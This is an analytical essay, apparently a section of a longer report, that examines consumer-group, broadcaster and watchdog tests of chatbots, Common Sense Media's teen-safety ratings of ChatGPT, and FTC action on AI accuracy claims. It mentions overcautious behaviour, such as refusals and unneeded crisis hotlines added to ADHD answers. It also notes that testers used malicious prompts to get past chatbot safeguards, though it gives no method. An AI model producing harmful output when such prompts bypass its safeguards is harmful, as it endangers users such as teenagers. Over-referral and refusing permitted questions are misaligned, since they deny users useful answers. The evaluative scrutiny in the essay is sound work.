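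The public has to trust the auditor's reading of evidence it can't see, as it already does with METR's reviews of Anthropic. Few people have the expertise to do these audits, and many of them have worked for the companies they would audit or might like to. The audits would also mostly concern security and very large risks, so a company could reach a high level of assurance while its chatbot gave poor advice about debt. Some laws will soon require audits of large developers, but that doesn't by itself make the auditors strict.

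Edelman proposed some remedies in 2009 that would also suit AI certifiers. A certifier that carelessly approved an untrustworthy company could be liable to the people who relied on it, which would give certifiers a financial reason to be strict. Regulators could also require certifiers to publish the complaints they receive about certified companies. Liability might drive certifiers out of the business or raise their fees, as Edelman partly acknowledged. Publishing complaints would be cheap but may not achieve much by itself. TRUSTe's own website showed that it received hundreds of complaints a month and had required no changes in response, and companies kept paying for the seal.

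## What have consumer organisations found by testing chatbots?

Consumer organisations can test a chatbot without the company's permission or funding. They can use the product just as the public does, with its filters, default settings and web search. Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* describes one such test from September 2025, in which researchers put 40 common questions to six AI tools.

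### How Which? tested six tools

The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?* that each topic included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. The researchers asked every question from a British internet address in a clean browser, so earlier chats couldn't influence the answer. Experts, including staff from the Which? money and legal helplines, then marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. The mark for ethical responsibility depended on whether an answer carried clear warnings, such as advice to see a doctor. Which? combined the marks into a score out of 100.

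The table also gives the results of a smaller test on money questions, which Which? ran in 2026.

| Tool | 2025 score (40 questions) | 2026 score (15 money questions) | Accuracy alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 | 60 | 58 |
| Google's AI Overviews | 70 | 63 | 61 |
| Gemini | 69 | 68 | 67 |
| Copilot | 68 | 66 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| Meta AI | 55 | not tested | not tested |

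ChatGPT came second to last in 2025, although it was the most used tool in the organisation's survey of 4,189 British adults. One trick question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, when the actual allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

Meta AI, which came last overall, corrected the allowance. Perplexity, which came first, responded to a question about tax refunds by linking to firms that charge high fees as well as to the free government service. So even the top overall score gives little assurance that any particular answer is reliable.

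### What 40 questions can separate

Suppose ChatGPT's 64 were a simple pass rate, with 64% of its answers right and the rest wrong. The 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{40}} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15 points either way. That range, from 49 to 79, includes the score of every other tool in the test.

The real margin is probably smaller, because the experts gave partial marks such as 50 or 75. These lie closer to the average than 0 or 100, so chance moves the total less. If a tool's marks typically differed from its average by 20 points (a guess), the margin would be about 6 points. The tools also answered the same questions, so a hard question lowered all their scores and had less effect on the gaps between them.

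However, the formula is meant for a random sample of the questions people ask, but Which? chose its questions to cover certain topics and included some trick questions. Each tool answered each question only once, so a different answer on another day could have changed its score. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions. Which? scaled up their score, but those 28 may have been easier or harder than the rest.

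Meta AI probably did worse than the others, and ChatGPT may have done slightly worse than the top four. The top four were within three points of each other, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from their order.

### A second test with a different winner

Perplexity fell from first in 2025 to joint last in 2026. It may have got worse, but the second test used fewer, different questions and slightly different marking criteria. With 15 questions, a simple pass rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points.

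The individual mistakes are more informative than the ranking. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that didn't exist and an advice service that had closed. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. When the researchers didn't say they were in the UK, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave travel insurance advice that didn't apply there.

Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample and said it had not been able to see the searches. OpenAI said its own tests, with web search switched on, produced different results. Microsoft replied that its AI services were not meant to replace professional advice, and Perplexity did not respond.

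In the podcast interview *Can AI replace financial advice?* (Rowe), the data journalist Josh Wilson, who ran the test, called it "just a snapshot". He argued that if Which? could get these answers, anybody could, and that bad answers for even one user in 20 could do enormous harm. That is a good reason to publish the mistakes, but ranking the tools also requires knowing how often each one makes them. Outsiders could check those error rates more easily if testers published every question and answer. A second laboratory exposed the error in Consumer Reports' car-seat tests because it could repeat them.

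A test by a company, psyfi money, produced nearly the opposite ranking on British finance questions. ChatGPT came first with 82 out of 100, followed by Claude with 72 and then Perplexity, according to DIGIT. Claude had wrongly described the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as registered with the British financial regulator. A finance company has its own reasons to publicise such a test, so this ranking deserves no more weight than the Which? ranking.

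### What Consumer Reports found

Consumer Reports has published examples of chatbots' mistakes rather than scores. In *Consumer Reports experts put AI chatbots to the test!*, Kraus describes how the organisation compared five chatbots' health and safety advice with its own experts' advice. Gemini's advice on where to put carbon monoxide alarms was nearly right, but it suggested putting one inside an attached garage, where the temperature can damage the sensor. Copilot recommended types of water filter without explaining that only some filters of those types remove PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals.

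The most serious failure concerned water beads, small toys that swell in water and can block a child's bowel or airway. Consumer Reports says children should not play with them, but Meta AI mentioned parental supervision only in passing. A parent who didn't know about the danger would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

For Consumer Reports' *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?*, a reporter asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the most reliable three-row SUV. The chatbots almost always included a very reliable Toyota, but they also suggested several models with poor records, and ChatGPT recommended cars that didn't exist. Gemini listed the Lexus GX's Consumer Reports reliability score as a perfect 100, when it was actually 46. Gemini's link led to an older article about used cars, so a user could find the mistake by opening it.

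### How the definition of failure changes the result

Several groups have tested chatbots on the news, and their results seem contradictory. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reported in 2025 that 45% of answers had a significant problem. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best chatbots answered more than 90% of questions about that day's news correctly. The startup Forum AI then reported a 90% failure rate on questions about American elections in May 2026.

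EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) contains enough detail to show how much depends on the definition. Journalists at 22 broadcasters marked 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity without knowing which chatbot had written them. The 30 core questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the researchers didn't choose them to provoke mistakes. The same answers support at least four different headlines:

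| What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| A significant factual error, leaving aside quotations | 17% |
| A significant factual error or misquotation | 20% |
| Any significant problem, including poor sourcing or missing context | 45% |
| Any problem at all, however small | 81% |

Forum AI's 90% failure rate for election answers also combines several kinds of problem. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and checked the answers for factual errors, political bias and poor sources. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Most of the failures, about 54% of all election answers, therefore involved only bias or poor sources.

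Chatbots' accuracy also depends on how questions are asked. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested did best on multiple-choice questions about BBC stories that were only hours old. When the same chatbots had to answer in their own words, as they do for users, accuracy fell by 11–13%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* reports that they did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise, and that they were least accurate in Hindi.

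### Tests built around false stories

In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims circulating online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard ran the audit again in May, but readers have to give their contact details to get the full report.

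NewsGuard tests each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). Since few people write malicious prompts, the combined result isn't the error rate for ordinary questions.

The choice of claims also seems to have a large effect on the failure rate. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that the rate fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. The drop is more likely to come from new claims than from a sudden improvement in 11 products from different companies.

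These monthly rates count a refusal to answer as a failure, but the headline figure in NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) leaves refusals out. Chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. If refusals count as failures, the chatbots improved, with the total falling from 49% to 35%. The rate of false claims is more useful to someone who wants protection from falsehoods, and the combined rate is more useful to someone who wants useful answers.

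In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR compared six chatbots with ordinary search engines, which the other tests did not do (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They asked one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR compared complete failures, such as an answer that never challenged the false story, or a first page of search results where every relevant link repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. A user who gives up a chatbot because of its one-in-four failure rate may be worse off with a list of links.

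Google disagreed with the method, saying that such queries were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. The point about rarity is fair, but context doesn't help much if it comes too late. Meta AI, for example, repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

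### Do testers agree on which chatbot is better?

Four chatbots appear in the EBU study, both Which? tests and NewsGuard's audit of August 2025, whose results Euronews (2025) reported.

| Test | What it measured | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | Any significant problem | Perplexity, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini |
| The same answers | Significant factual errors, without quotations | Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot, ChatGPT |
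| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Repeating false claims | Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity |
| Which?, September 2025 | Experts' overall marks | Perplexity, Gemini, Copilot, ChatGPT |
| Which?, 2026 | Experts' marks on money questions | Gemini, Copilot, then ChatGPT and Perplexity |

NewsGuard's order is the exact reverse of the EBU's main ranking from a few months earlier. Gemini came last in the EBU ranking because 72% of its answers had serious sourcing problems, but it had the fewest significant factual errors. That lead disappears if misquotations count as errors, because all four chatbots then have error rates between 18% and 22%. Using the same EBU study, a reader who only wants the right answer and a reader who wants to check the source could reasonably choose different products.

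Chatbots rank differently from test to test. Gemini beat ChatGPT in four of the five rows, but Forum AI found factual errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had done best in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, where it repeated false claims in 10% of its answers.

The two results for Claude aren't necessarily in conflict, because a chatbot can avoid a famous falsehood and still get dates or numbers wrong. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If 2% of factual statements are wrong and mistakes are independent, about 10% of answers with five statements will contain at least one error, compared with about 40% of answers with 25. Two chatbots with the same error rate per statement could therefore get very different scores if one gives longer answers. It is unclear whether answer length explains the gap between ChatGPT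 and Claude.

Forum AI's grader was an AI system that agreed with the company's experts 86% of the time. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the data, and the other three companies didn't comment. The study found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain factual errors. If that finding holds up, users have reason to check polished answers more carefully.

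### Testers that compete with chatbots

Unlike TRUSTe, these testers don't depend on fees from the companies they test, but several compete with chatbots for the same audience. Which? sells a money advice subscription for £49 a year and advertised it in the article about its 2026 test. Wilson joked on the podcast that perfect scores for the chatbots would be "bad news for me". Consumer Reports compared the chatbots' car advice with advice from AskCR, its own AI adviser for members, though it acknowledged that AskCR can make mistakes too.

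The broadcasters in the EBU study risk losing readers to AI summaries, and in their report they ask regulators to consider how prominently AI assistants display public broadcasters' content. Forum AI benefits if people believe that chatbots need outside evaluation. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta, whose chatbot was not among the four Forum AI tested. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) invites online platforms to ask about access to the data behind its audits, so some of the companies NewsGuard tests are also potential customers.

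Differences in testers' questions, definitions and dates are more likely to explain how they rank companies and why their rankings disagree. Neither this kind of competition nor the Future of Life Institute's campaigning easily explains those results.

### How quickly the results go stale

Neither the EBU's nor Which?'s scores describe today's ChatGPT, because newer models have since been released. The EBU study tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o in May and June 2025, but GPT-5 had become the default by the time the report came out in October. Which? tested its six tools in September 2025 and, according to MLex's *Meta AI, ChatGPT among AI chatbots giving risky advice* (2025), published the results on 18 November. OpenAI's reply called GPT-5 its latest default model, but its reply to the 2026 test referred to GPT-5.5, which has also since been replaced.

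Repeated tests can at least show whether answers are getting better or worse. The BBC marked answers about its own news in two rounds, about six months apart, and the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Some of that drop is probably real progress, although the questions changed and the BBC switched from mostly paid versions of the chatbots to free ones.

Publishing a test can also change the results of the next one. After NPR shared the queries that Microsoft's Bing had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Those fixes help anyone who asks the same questions, but a tester who reused them would find an improvement even if the products handled every other false story as badly as before. Testers therefore need to keep some questions secret or write new ones each time.

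## How reliable are child-safety ratings of AI products?

The best-known child-safety ratings of AI products come from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that has long reviewed films and games for families and also campaigns on children's use of technology. Its Youth AI Safety Institute rates chatbots, companion apps and AI toys. In the summer of 2026, the institute gave ChatGPT the same prompts before and after OpenAI added a mode for teenagers, to compare the answers.

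### How the institute arrives at a risk level

Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that testers pose as teenagers, where possible on teen accounts with the product's protections switched on, so they test the product a child would use, not just the model. Common Sense Media then rates the product's risk as minimal, low, moderate, high or unacceptable on each of eight principles: AI should keep children safe, work as intended, treat people fairly, put people first, support human relationships, be trustworthy, use data responsibly, and be transparent and accountable.

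The institute also tests for "Red Lines", which are harms that could badly injure or kill a child. The current five are suicide and self-harm, sexual exploitation, dangerous substances, delusions, and disordered eating. A product must detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis.

The institute considers the severity and likelihood of each harm, and a severe harm that happens often enough decides the overall rating by itself. In its published grid, a severe harm means "high" risk even if it is unlikely, and "unacceptable" risk if it is any more likely. This is sensible, because good homework help doesn't make up for ignoring a suicidal message, but it also means that many quite different products can get the worst rating.

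The rating also depends on how many children use the product, so the institute may tolerate a failure rate in a niche app that it wouldn't accept in ChatGPT. That is reasonable for a regulator, but a parent choosing for one child needs to know the failure rate, regardless of how many other children use the app. Experts also set the final level by judgment rather than by a formula.

The institute takes money from philanthropists and technology companies, including some whose products it rates, and says it has complete editorial independence. OpenAI is one of Common Sense Media's funders, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI still got the worst possible rating, so its money evidently didn't buy a good one. The rating is weaker evidence that funding doesn't influence the institute's other decisions, such as which products to test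 and when.

### What worked in ChatGPT for Teens, and what didn't

OpenAI launched the teen mode on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised "stronger built-in safety protections", including safety alerts to linked parents "in limited high-risk situations" and a chatbot that wouldn't encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. The mode switches on for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18.

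The institute published its assessment, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), on 7 October. Its testers had run more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. They rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch. It generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and the clinicians who reviewed its answers thought much of the advice was sound. The "unacceptable" rating came largely from failures to connect teenagers in crisis with help and to keep parents informed, so a parent who saw only the rating might misunderstand what went wrong.

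To test crisis referrals, three psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what each answer offered.

| The answer included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
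| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the warranted referrals. But only 6% of its answers failed to mention a trusted adult, so at least 20 of those 26 percentage points came from answers that told the teenager to talk to one. That advice is better than no help, but it isn't a substitute for a hotline, especially if the adults at home are part of the problem.

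If the prompts were independent, the margin of error for the 74% would be about 6 points, so ChatGPT would still be far below 95%. The change from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. The 10-point fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, but some of the prompts formed sequences, which makes the effective sample smaller. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The test is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT missed many referrals, but weaker evidence that the teen mode made it worse.

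Results also varied by topic. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT offered some resource 88% of the time in both rounds. That is below the 95% threshold, but results for single topics are based on fewer prompts. If a topic had 25 prompts, a chatbot with a true rate of 95% would still score 88% or less about 13% of the time. Between rounds, the share of answers with a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

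A test that requires a minimum detection rate should also measure false alarms, because a chatbot that added a hotline to every answer would pass with 100%. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists judged that none of them needed one. The institute criticised this too, noting that teenagers may stop reading referrals they see too often.

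Common Sense Media's criteria can be difficult for a developer to follow. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) criticised chatbots for ending their answers with questions that kept teenagers talking. In 2026 the organisation criticised ChatGPT because such questions had almost disappeared. The criticisms are compatible, since "Do you want to talk more about this?" prolongs a chat and "Are you safe right now?" checks for danger. But a company that responded to the first criticism by simply cutting the number of questions would have caused the problem described in the second.

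### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI told Fried (2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*) that the tests didn't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Some of the company's specific objections are about what ChatGPT does, and others are about what it should do.

| The institute's finding | OpenAI's reply | Type of dispute | What would settle the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
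| No parental alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts | Much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking | Mostly factual | The same test on accounts linked for at least a day |
| No adult-registered account moved to the teen mode within seven days | Predicting age takes several signals and up to two weeks | Both | A longer test, plus figures on how soon real teenagers are moved |
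| Fewer answers named a hotline | Larger-scale company data show more hotline resources displayed to under-18s | Factual | The share of real crisis conversations with a hotline, before and after |
| Students can leave study mode during hours that a parent has set | The flexibility is deliberate | Purpose | Nothing; both sides agree on what happens |

The dispute over alerts is the most serious. Testers posing as four invented teenagers created new accounts, linked each to a parent account and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for a few minutes to an hour, but no alerts arrived. In the main test, which ran for weeks, the institute received four alerts, two before the launch and two after. It concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

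After seeing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI told the institute that linking takes about three hours, and then added this to a help page. This explanation fits the same pattern, because the accounts that produced alerts were older and had had more time to finish linking. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that "several" had been past the activation period and still sent nothing.

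Only those older accounts count against OpenAI's explanation, and there may be too few of them to show how often alerts fail. If there were five, for example, a system that worked up to 45% of the time could still plausibly have sent no alerts. One of the alerts before the launch came three days after the first crisis-level message, which a three-hour delay can't explain. The two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour of testing on those topics, so the system can work quickly.

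OpenAI could resolve much of this by checking its records and publishing when each test account finished linking and whether the company's software flagged the conversations. Whatever the records show, parents who linked an account in August and assumed alerts would work immediately were wrong, and the help page didn't yet warn them.

OpenAI and the institute also disagree about when a parent should get an alert. OpenAI promised alerts only in "limited" situations, whereas the institute thinks 15 minutes of explicit conversation should be enough to trigger one. A more sensitive system would catch more emergencies but also send more false alarms. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and it isn't obvious that alerting him would make the child safer.

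For the age test, the institute used accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework, sometimes saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its answers, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to teen mode. A seven-day test can't disprove a claim about two weeks, but Fowler (2026), writing for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, fairly points out that a week is a long time for a child to go without those protections.

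OpenAI says it gives users some extra content protections while it decides whether to put them in the teen mode, though weaker ones than in that mode. The institute saw no change. Outsiders could look for these protections by comparing answers on such accounts with answers on ordinary adult accounts. Whether a user's statement that they are a minor should be enough to trigger the teen mode depends on the system's purpose, because acting on every such statement would also restrict some adults.

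Both tests used staged accounts, which is a particular problem because OpenAI's age prediction uses an account's age and the times when someone is active. A week of testers' prompts may not resemble a real teenager's habits. The tests are still useful, but real accounts may not fail at the same rate as staged ones.

OpenAI's hotline data and the institute's results could both be correct. Suppose 10,000 teenagers had conversations that called for a hotline before the launch and 20,000 did afterwards. If ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of the first group and 23% of the second, the number of hotlines shown would rise from 3,300 to 4,600 even though each teenager was less likely to see one. The count would also rise if ChatGPT showed more hotlines to people who didn't need them. Parents need to know the rate among conversations that warranted a hotline. OpenAI could estimate it by having clinicians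 review a random sample of conversations, with suitable privacy protections.

### A second report with a higher failure rate

In November, a campaign group published "Safety Not Found", a report that judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children harmful. The report's press release, summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), names the publisher as the Center for Countering Digital Harm, as does a December release, the basis of Newsroom America's *Kerry Washington-Produced Documentary Tells Story Behind CCDH's Fight for Digital Accountability* (2026). In September, the group's website still used the name Center for Countering Digital Hate, as the page for Sarah K's *We will not be silenced* (2026) shows. Both names belong to one organisation, since the initials, CCDH, and the chief executive, Imran Ahmed,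 are the same.

CCDH's 41% and the institute's 26% measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether ChatGPT has got worse since October. The institute's figure is the share of warranted referrals that ChatGPT missed, while the other is the share of responses that CCDH considered harmful. A response could include a hotline and still contain dangerous advice.

As in NewsGuard's tests, the failure rate also depends heavily on which prompts the testers choose. Imagine a chatbot that gives harmful answers to 2% of easy prompts and 60% of difficult ones. Its failure rate is about 41% if two-thirds of the prompts are difficult, but about 8% if a tenth are. In CCDH's tests, the rate doubled to 82% when researchers used simple techniques to get past the safeguards. Neither of CCDH's rates is the chance that an ordinary teenager's question will get a harmful answer.

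The two reports conflict on self-harm. The institute found that ChatGPT generally withheld instructions, whereas CCDH reported that it sometimes recommended methods. Different prompts, a different version of the chatbot or a broader definition of harm could explain the difference. If both groups published the chatbot's answers, with the most dangerous details removed, clinicians who work for neither group could judge them.

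CCDH also reported that ChatGPT failed to alert parents in almost all cases. This supports the institute's finding, provided CCDH's accounts had finished linking before the tests began.

An earlier CCDH study, "Fake Friend", is a closer comparison, though still an imperfect one. Its researchers set up three ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds and held structured conversations (Better Internet for Kids, 2026). They then repeated their questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The drop from more than half to 41% would suggest progress only if the prompts and the marking had stayed the same.

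CCDH asks the public for support to expose more harm, so alarming results help it raise money. It also says that safeguards mustn't "fail even once". That wish is understandable, but no chatbot could meet that standard in a test, so it can't help a parent choose between products.

### How the same products scored in earlier years

Common Sense Media has rated some chatbots more than once, and comparing those ratings gives a rough idea of whether its scale is stable. The August 2024 ratings below come from Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens*, and the August 2025 one comes from FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*.

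| Product | Earlier rating | Later rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Minimal (August 2024) | Moderate (2026) |
| Gemini for teenagers | Low (August 2024) | High |
| ChatGPT | Moderate (August 2025) | Unacceptable (October 2026) |

All three products moved two levels towards greater risk, and their order stayed the same. Stricter testing is a simpler explanation for three equal shifts than a change in every product. The institute says it has expanded its tests since 2025, and that its two latest assessments of ChatGPT don't directly measure changes in the product. Still, the products may all have become more dangerous, perhaps because they gained features or because more teenagers turned to them for emotional support.

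ChatGPT's latest rating change, from "high" to "unacceptable" risk, also partly reflects a change in how the institute presents its results. In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated ChatGPT high risk overall. A month later it jointly rated mental-health support from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unacceptable. The 2026 assessment combined the general and mental-health tests, and the institute describes the result as the same risk level as before. It did not conclude that the teen mode had made ChatGPT more dangerous overall, though a parent who saw the rating change could easily think so.

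The scale does separate some products. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Claude as a moderate risk, Google's Gemini for schools as high risk, and Grok and AI toys as unacceptable. Claude's terms require users to be adults, so its better rating isn't a recommendation for children. Claude also shared the "unacceptable" rating for mental-health support in 2025, so a parent comparing it with ChatGPT would need to know whether both overall ratings gave the same weight to crisis conversations.

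Common Sense Media has given many products its worst rating, including Meta AI. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) called companion apps including Character.AI, Nomi and Replika unacceptable for minors. ChatGPT refused every sexual roleplay prompt in the 2026 test but has the same overall rating as Grok, whose animated companion described virtual sex to a journalist.

The ratings for individual principles are more useful. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rates ChatGPT unacceptable on two principles, high on four and moderate on two. The specific findings are even more useful, because a parent worried about sexual content and a parent whose child has been depressed would draw different conclusions from the same assessment.

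### Has anyone checked the ratings against harm to real children?

No published study seems to have tested whether children who use products with better ratings come to less harm. The institute's 2025 assessment of mental-health support didn't evaluate long-term outcomes, whether hotlines help, or whether teenagers follow a chatbot's advice to seek professional care.

Each of those gaps affects how useful a referral score is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 50 teenagers who see a hotline contact it. Across 10,000 crisis conversations, a fall in the referral rate from 33% to 23% would mean that 1,000 fewer teenagers see a hotline and 20 fewer contact it. If one in five contacted it, 200 fewer would. Common Sense Media's clinicians have good reasons to want a hotline in these answers, but the test can't show how much difference a hotline makes.

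OpenAI is in a better position to find out which safeguards work. It introduced the teen mode gradually, so if teenagers received it in close to random order, it could compare how often those with and without the mode opened a crisis resource. It could also ask parents who received an alert whether it was accurate and arrived in time to help. With those results, the institute could give more weight to the safeguards that work.

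Checking the overall ratings would be harder because, even with reliable counts of users and harms, researchers would have to account for who chooses which product. If lonely or depressed teenagers are more likely to seek out companion apps, users of those apps would have worse outcomes even if the apps had no effect on them. Lawsuits don't provide a usable rate of harm either. Fowler counts at least a dozen that allege ChatGPT contributed to delusions, self-harm or suicide, but a product with over a billion weekly users would probably attract more lawsuits than a small app even if it were safer.

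## Do laws and public records make companies' safety claims more credible?

Lawsuits are a poor measure of how much harm a product does, but the threat of one can make a company's claims more believable. Suppose a false claim would earn a company *G*, and that with probability *q* somebody would expose it, costing the company *F* in penalties and lost business. Lying pays only if

$$G > qF$$

If a company would earn $200,000 by exaggerating an accuracy figure and lose $1 million if exposed, lying loses money on average once the chance of exposure passes 20%. An honest company risks much less by making the same claim, so the claim meets Spence's condition that a signal should cost bad sellers more than good ones.

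A promise of "responsible AI" is almost impossible to expose as false, because no particular fact about the product would disprove it. Even a huge fine therefore wouldn't deter companies from making it. American law calls boasts like this puffery and rarely treats them as deceptive. But a company needs evidence before it makes a specific claim, so the FTC can act against an unsupported one without proving it false.

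Companies often make both kinds of claim about the same product.

| Subject | Claim that commits the company to little | Claim that could turn out false | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado's detector of AI-written text | More accurate for average users | "98 percent" accurate | Tests on texts of known origin |
| Privacy of Apple's AI features | "Privacy. That's iPhone." | Apple publishes its server software within 90 days | A version still unpublished on day 91 |
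| ChatGPT's protections for teenagers | "Industry-leading" | OpenAI's software takes up to two weeks to predict a user's age | Teenagers' accounts still in adult mode in week three |
| ChatGPT's parental controls | "Built with safety in mind" | Linking a parent's account takes about three hours | A link that takes a day |

OpenAI called its protections "industry-leading" in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In its specific claims about ChatGPT, OpenAI admitted delays. These admissions don't help promote the product, but parents can plan around them.

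### The detector that was "98 percent" accurate

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised over 98% accuracy on text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing and was right about 53% of the time on other AI-generated text.

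A customer could have discovered a gap that large by testing the detector on 20 texts of known origin. A detector with 98% accuracy would make four or more mistakes in about 0.06% of such tests, and one with 53% accuracy would make fewer than four in about 0.3%. But Workado also claimed to have developed the tool with blog posts and Wikipedia entries, among other material. Customers couldn't check that, whereas a regulator can demand the company's records. The law adds most to the credibility of claims like this one, which are specific but concern things customers can't observe.

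The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The company may not advertise the accuracy of any AI detector without reliable evidence. It must email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The published terms, which mostly last 20 years, also require it to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Buyers may therefore learn more about the evidence for Workado's future claims than for those of competitors the FTC has never investigated.

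The terms include no fine or refunds. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, but a company that later breaks the order risks a fine of more than $50,000 per violation. In the formula above, *F* is small for a first offence and much larger for a second, so a company that cares little about its reputation might reasonably risk a first offence.

### Which claims the FTC pursues now

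Four months after the Workado order, the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The law firm Parker Poe (2025) explains that the original case relied largely on what customers might do with the tool, not on deception by Rytr. The commissioners concluded that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation, according to another law firm, Alston & Bird.

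The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the resulting policy a "dual approach". The FTC now brings fewer cases over what AI products can do, but it still pursues companies that allegedly make false statements about them. Companies therefore still take a legal risk if they make a specific false claim about a product's accuracy. But buyers can infer little from a lack of FTC action against a product that is easy to misuse, because the agency may have decided not to bring such cases.

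The policy became harder to predict in July 2026, when the FTC proposed treating chatbot answers that reflect "ideological objectives" as possible violations of consumer law. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that this could include chatbots trained to avoid discriminating against particular groups. Techdirt's opinion piece *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. If the FTC adopts the proposal, users who read about a case against a chatbot's maker will need to check whether it concerns a false claim or the chatbot's politics.

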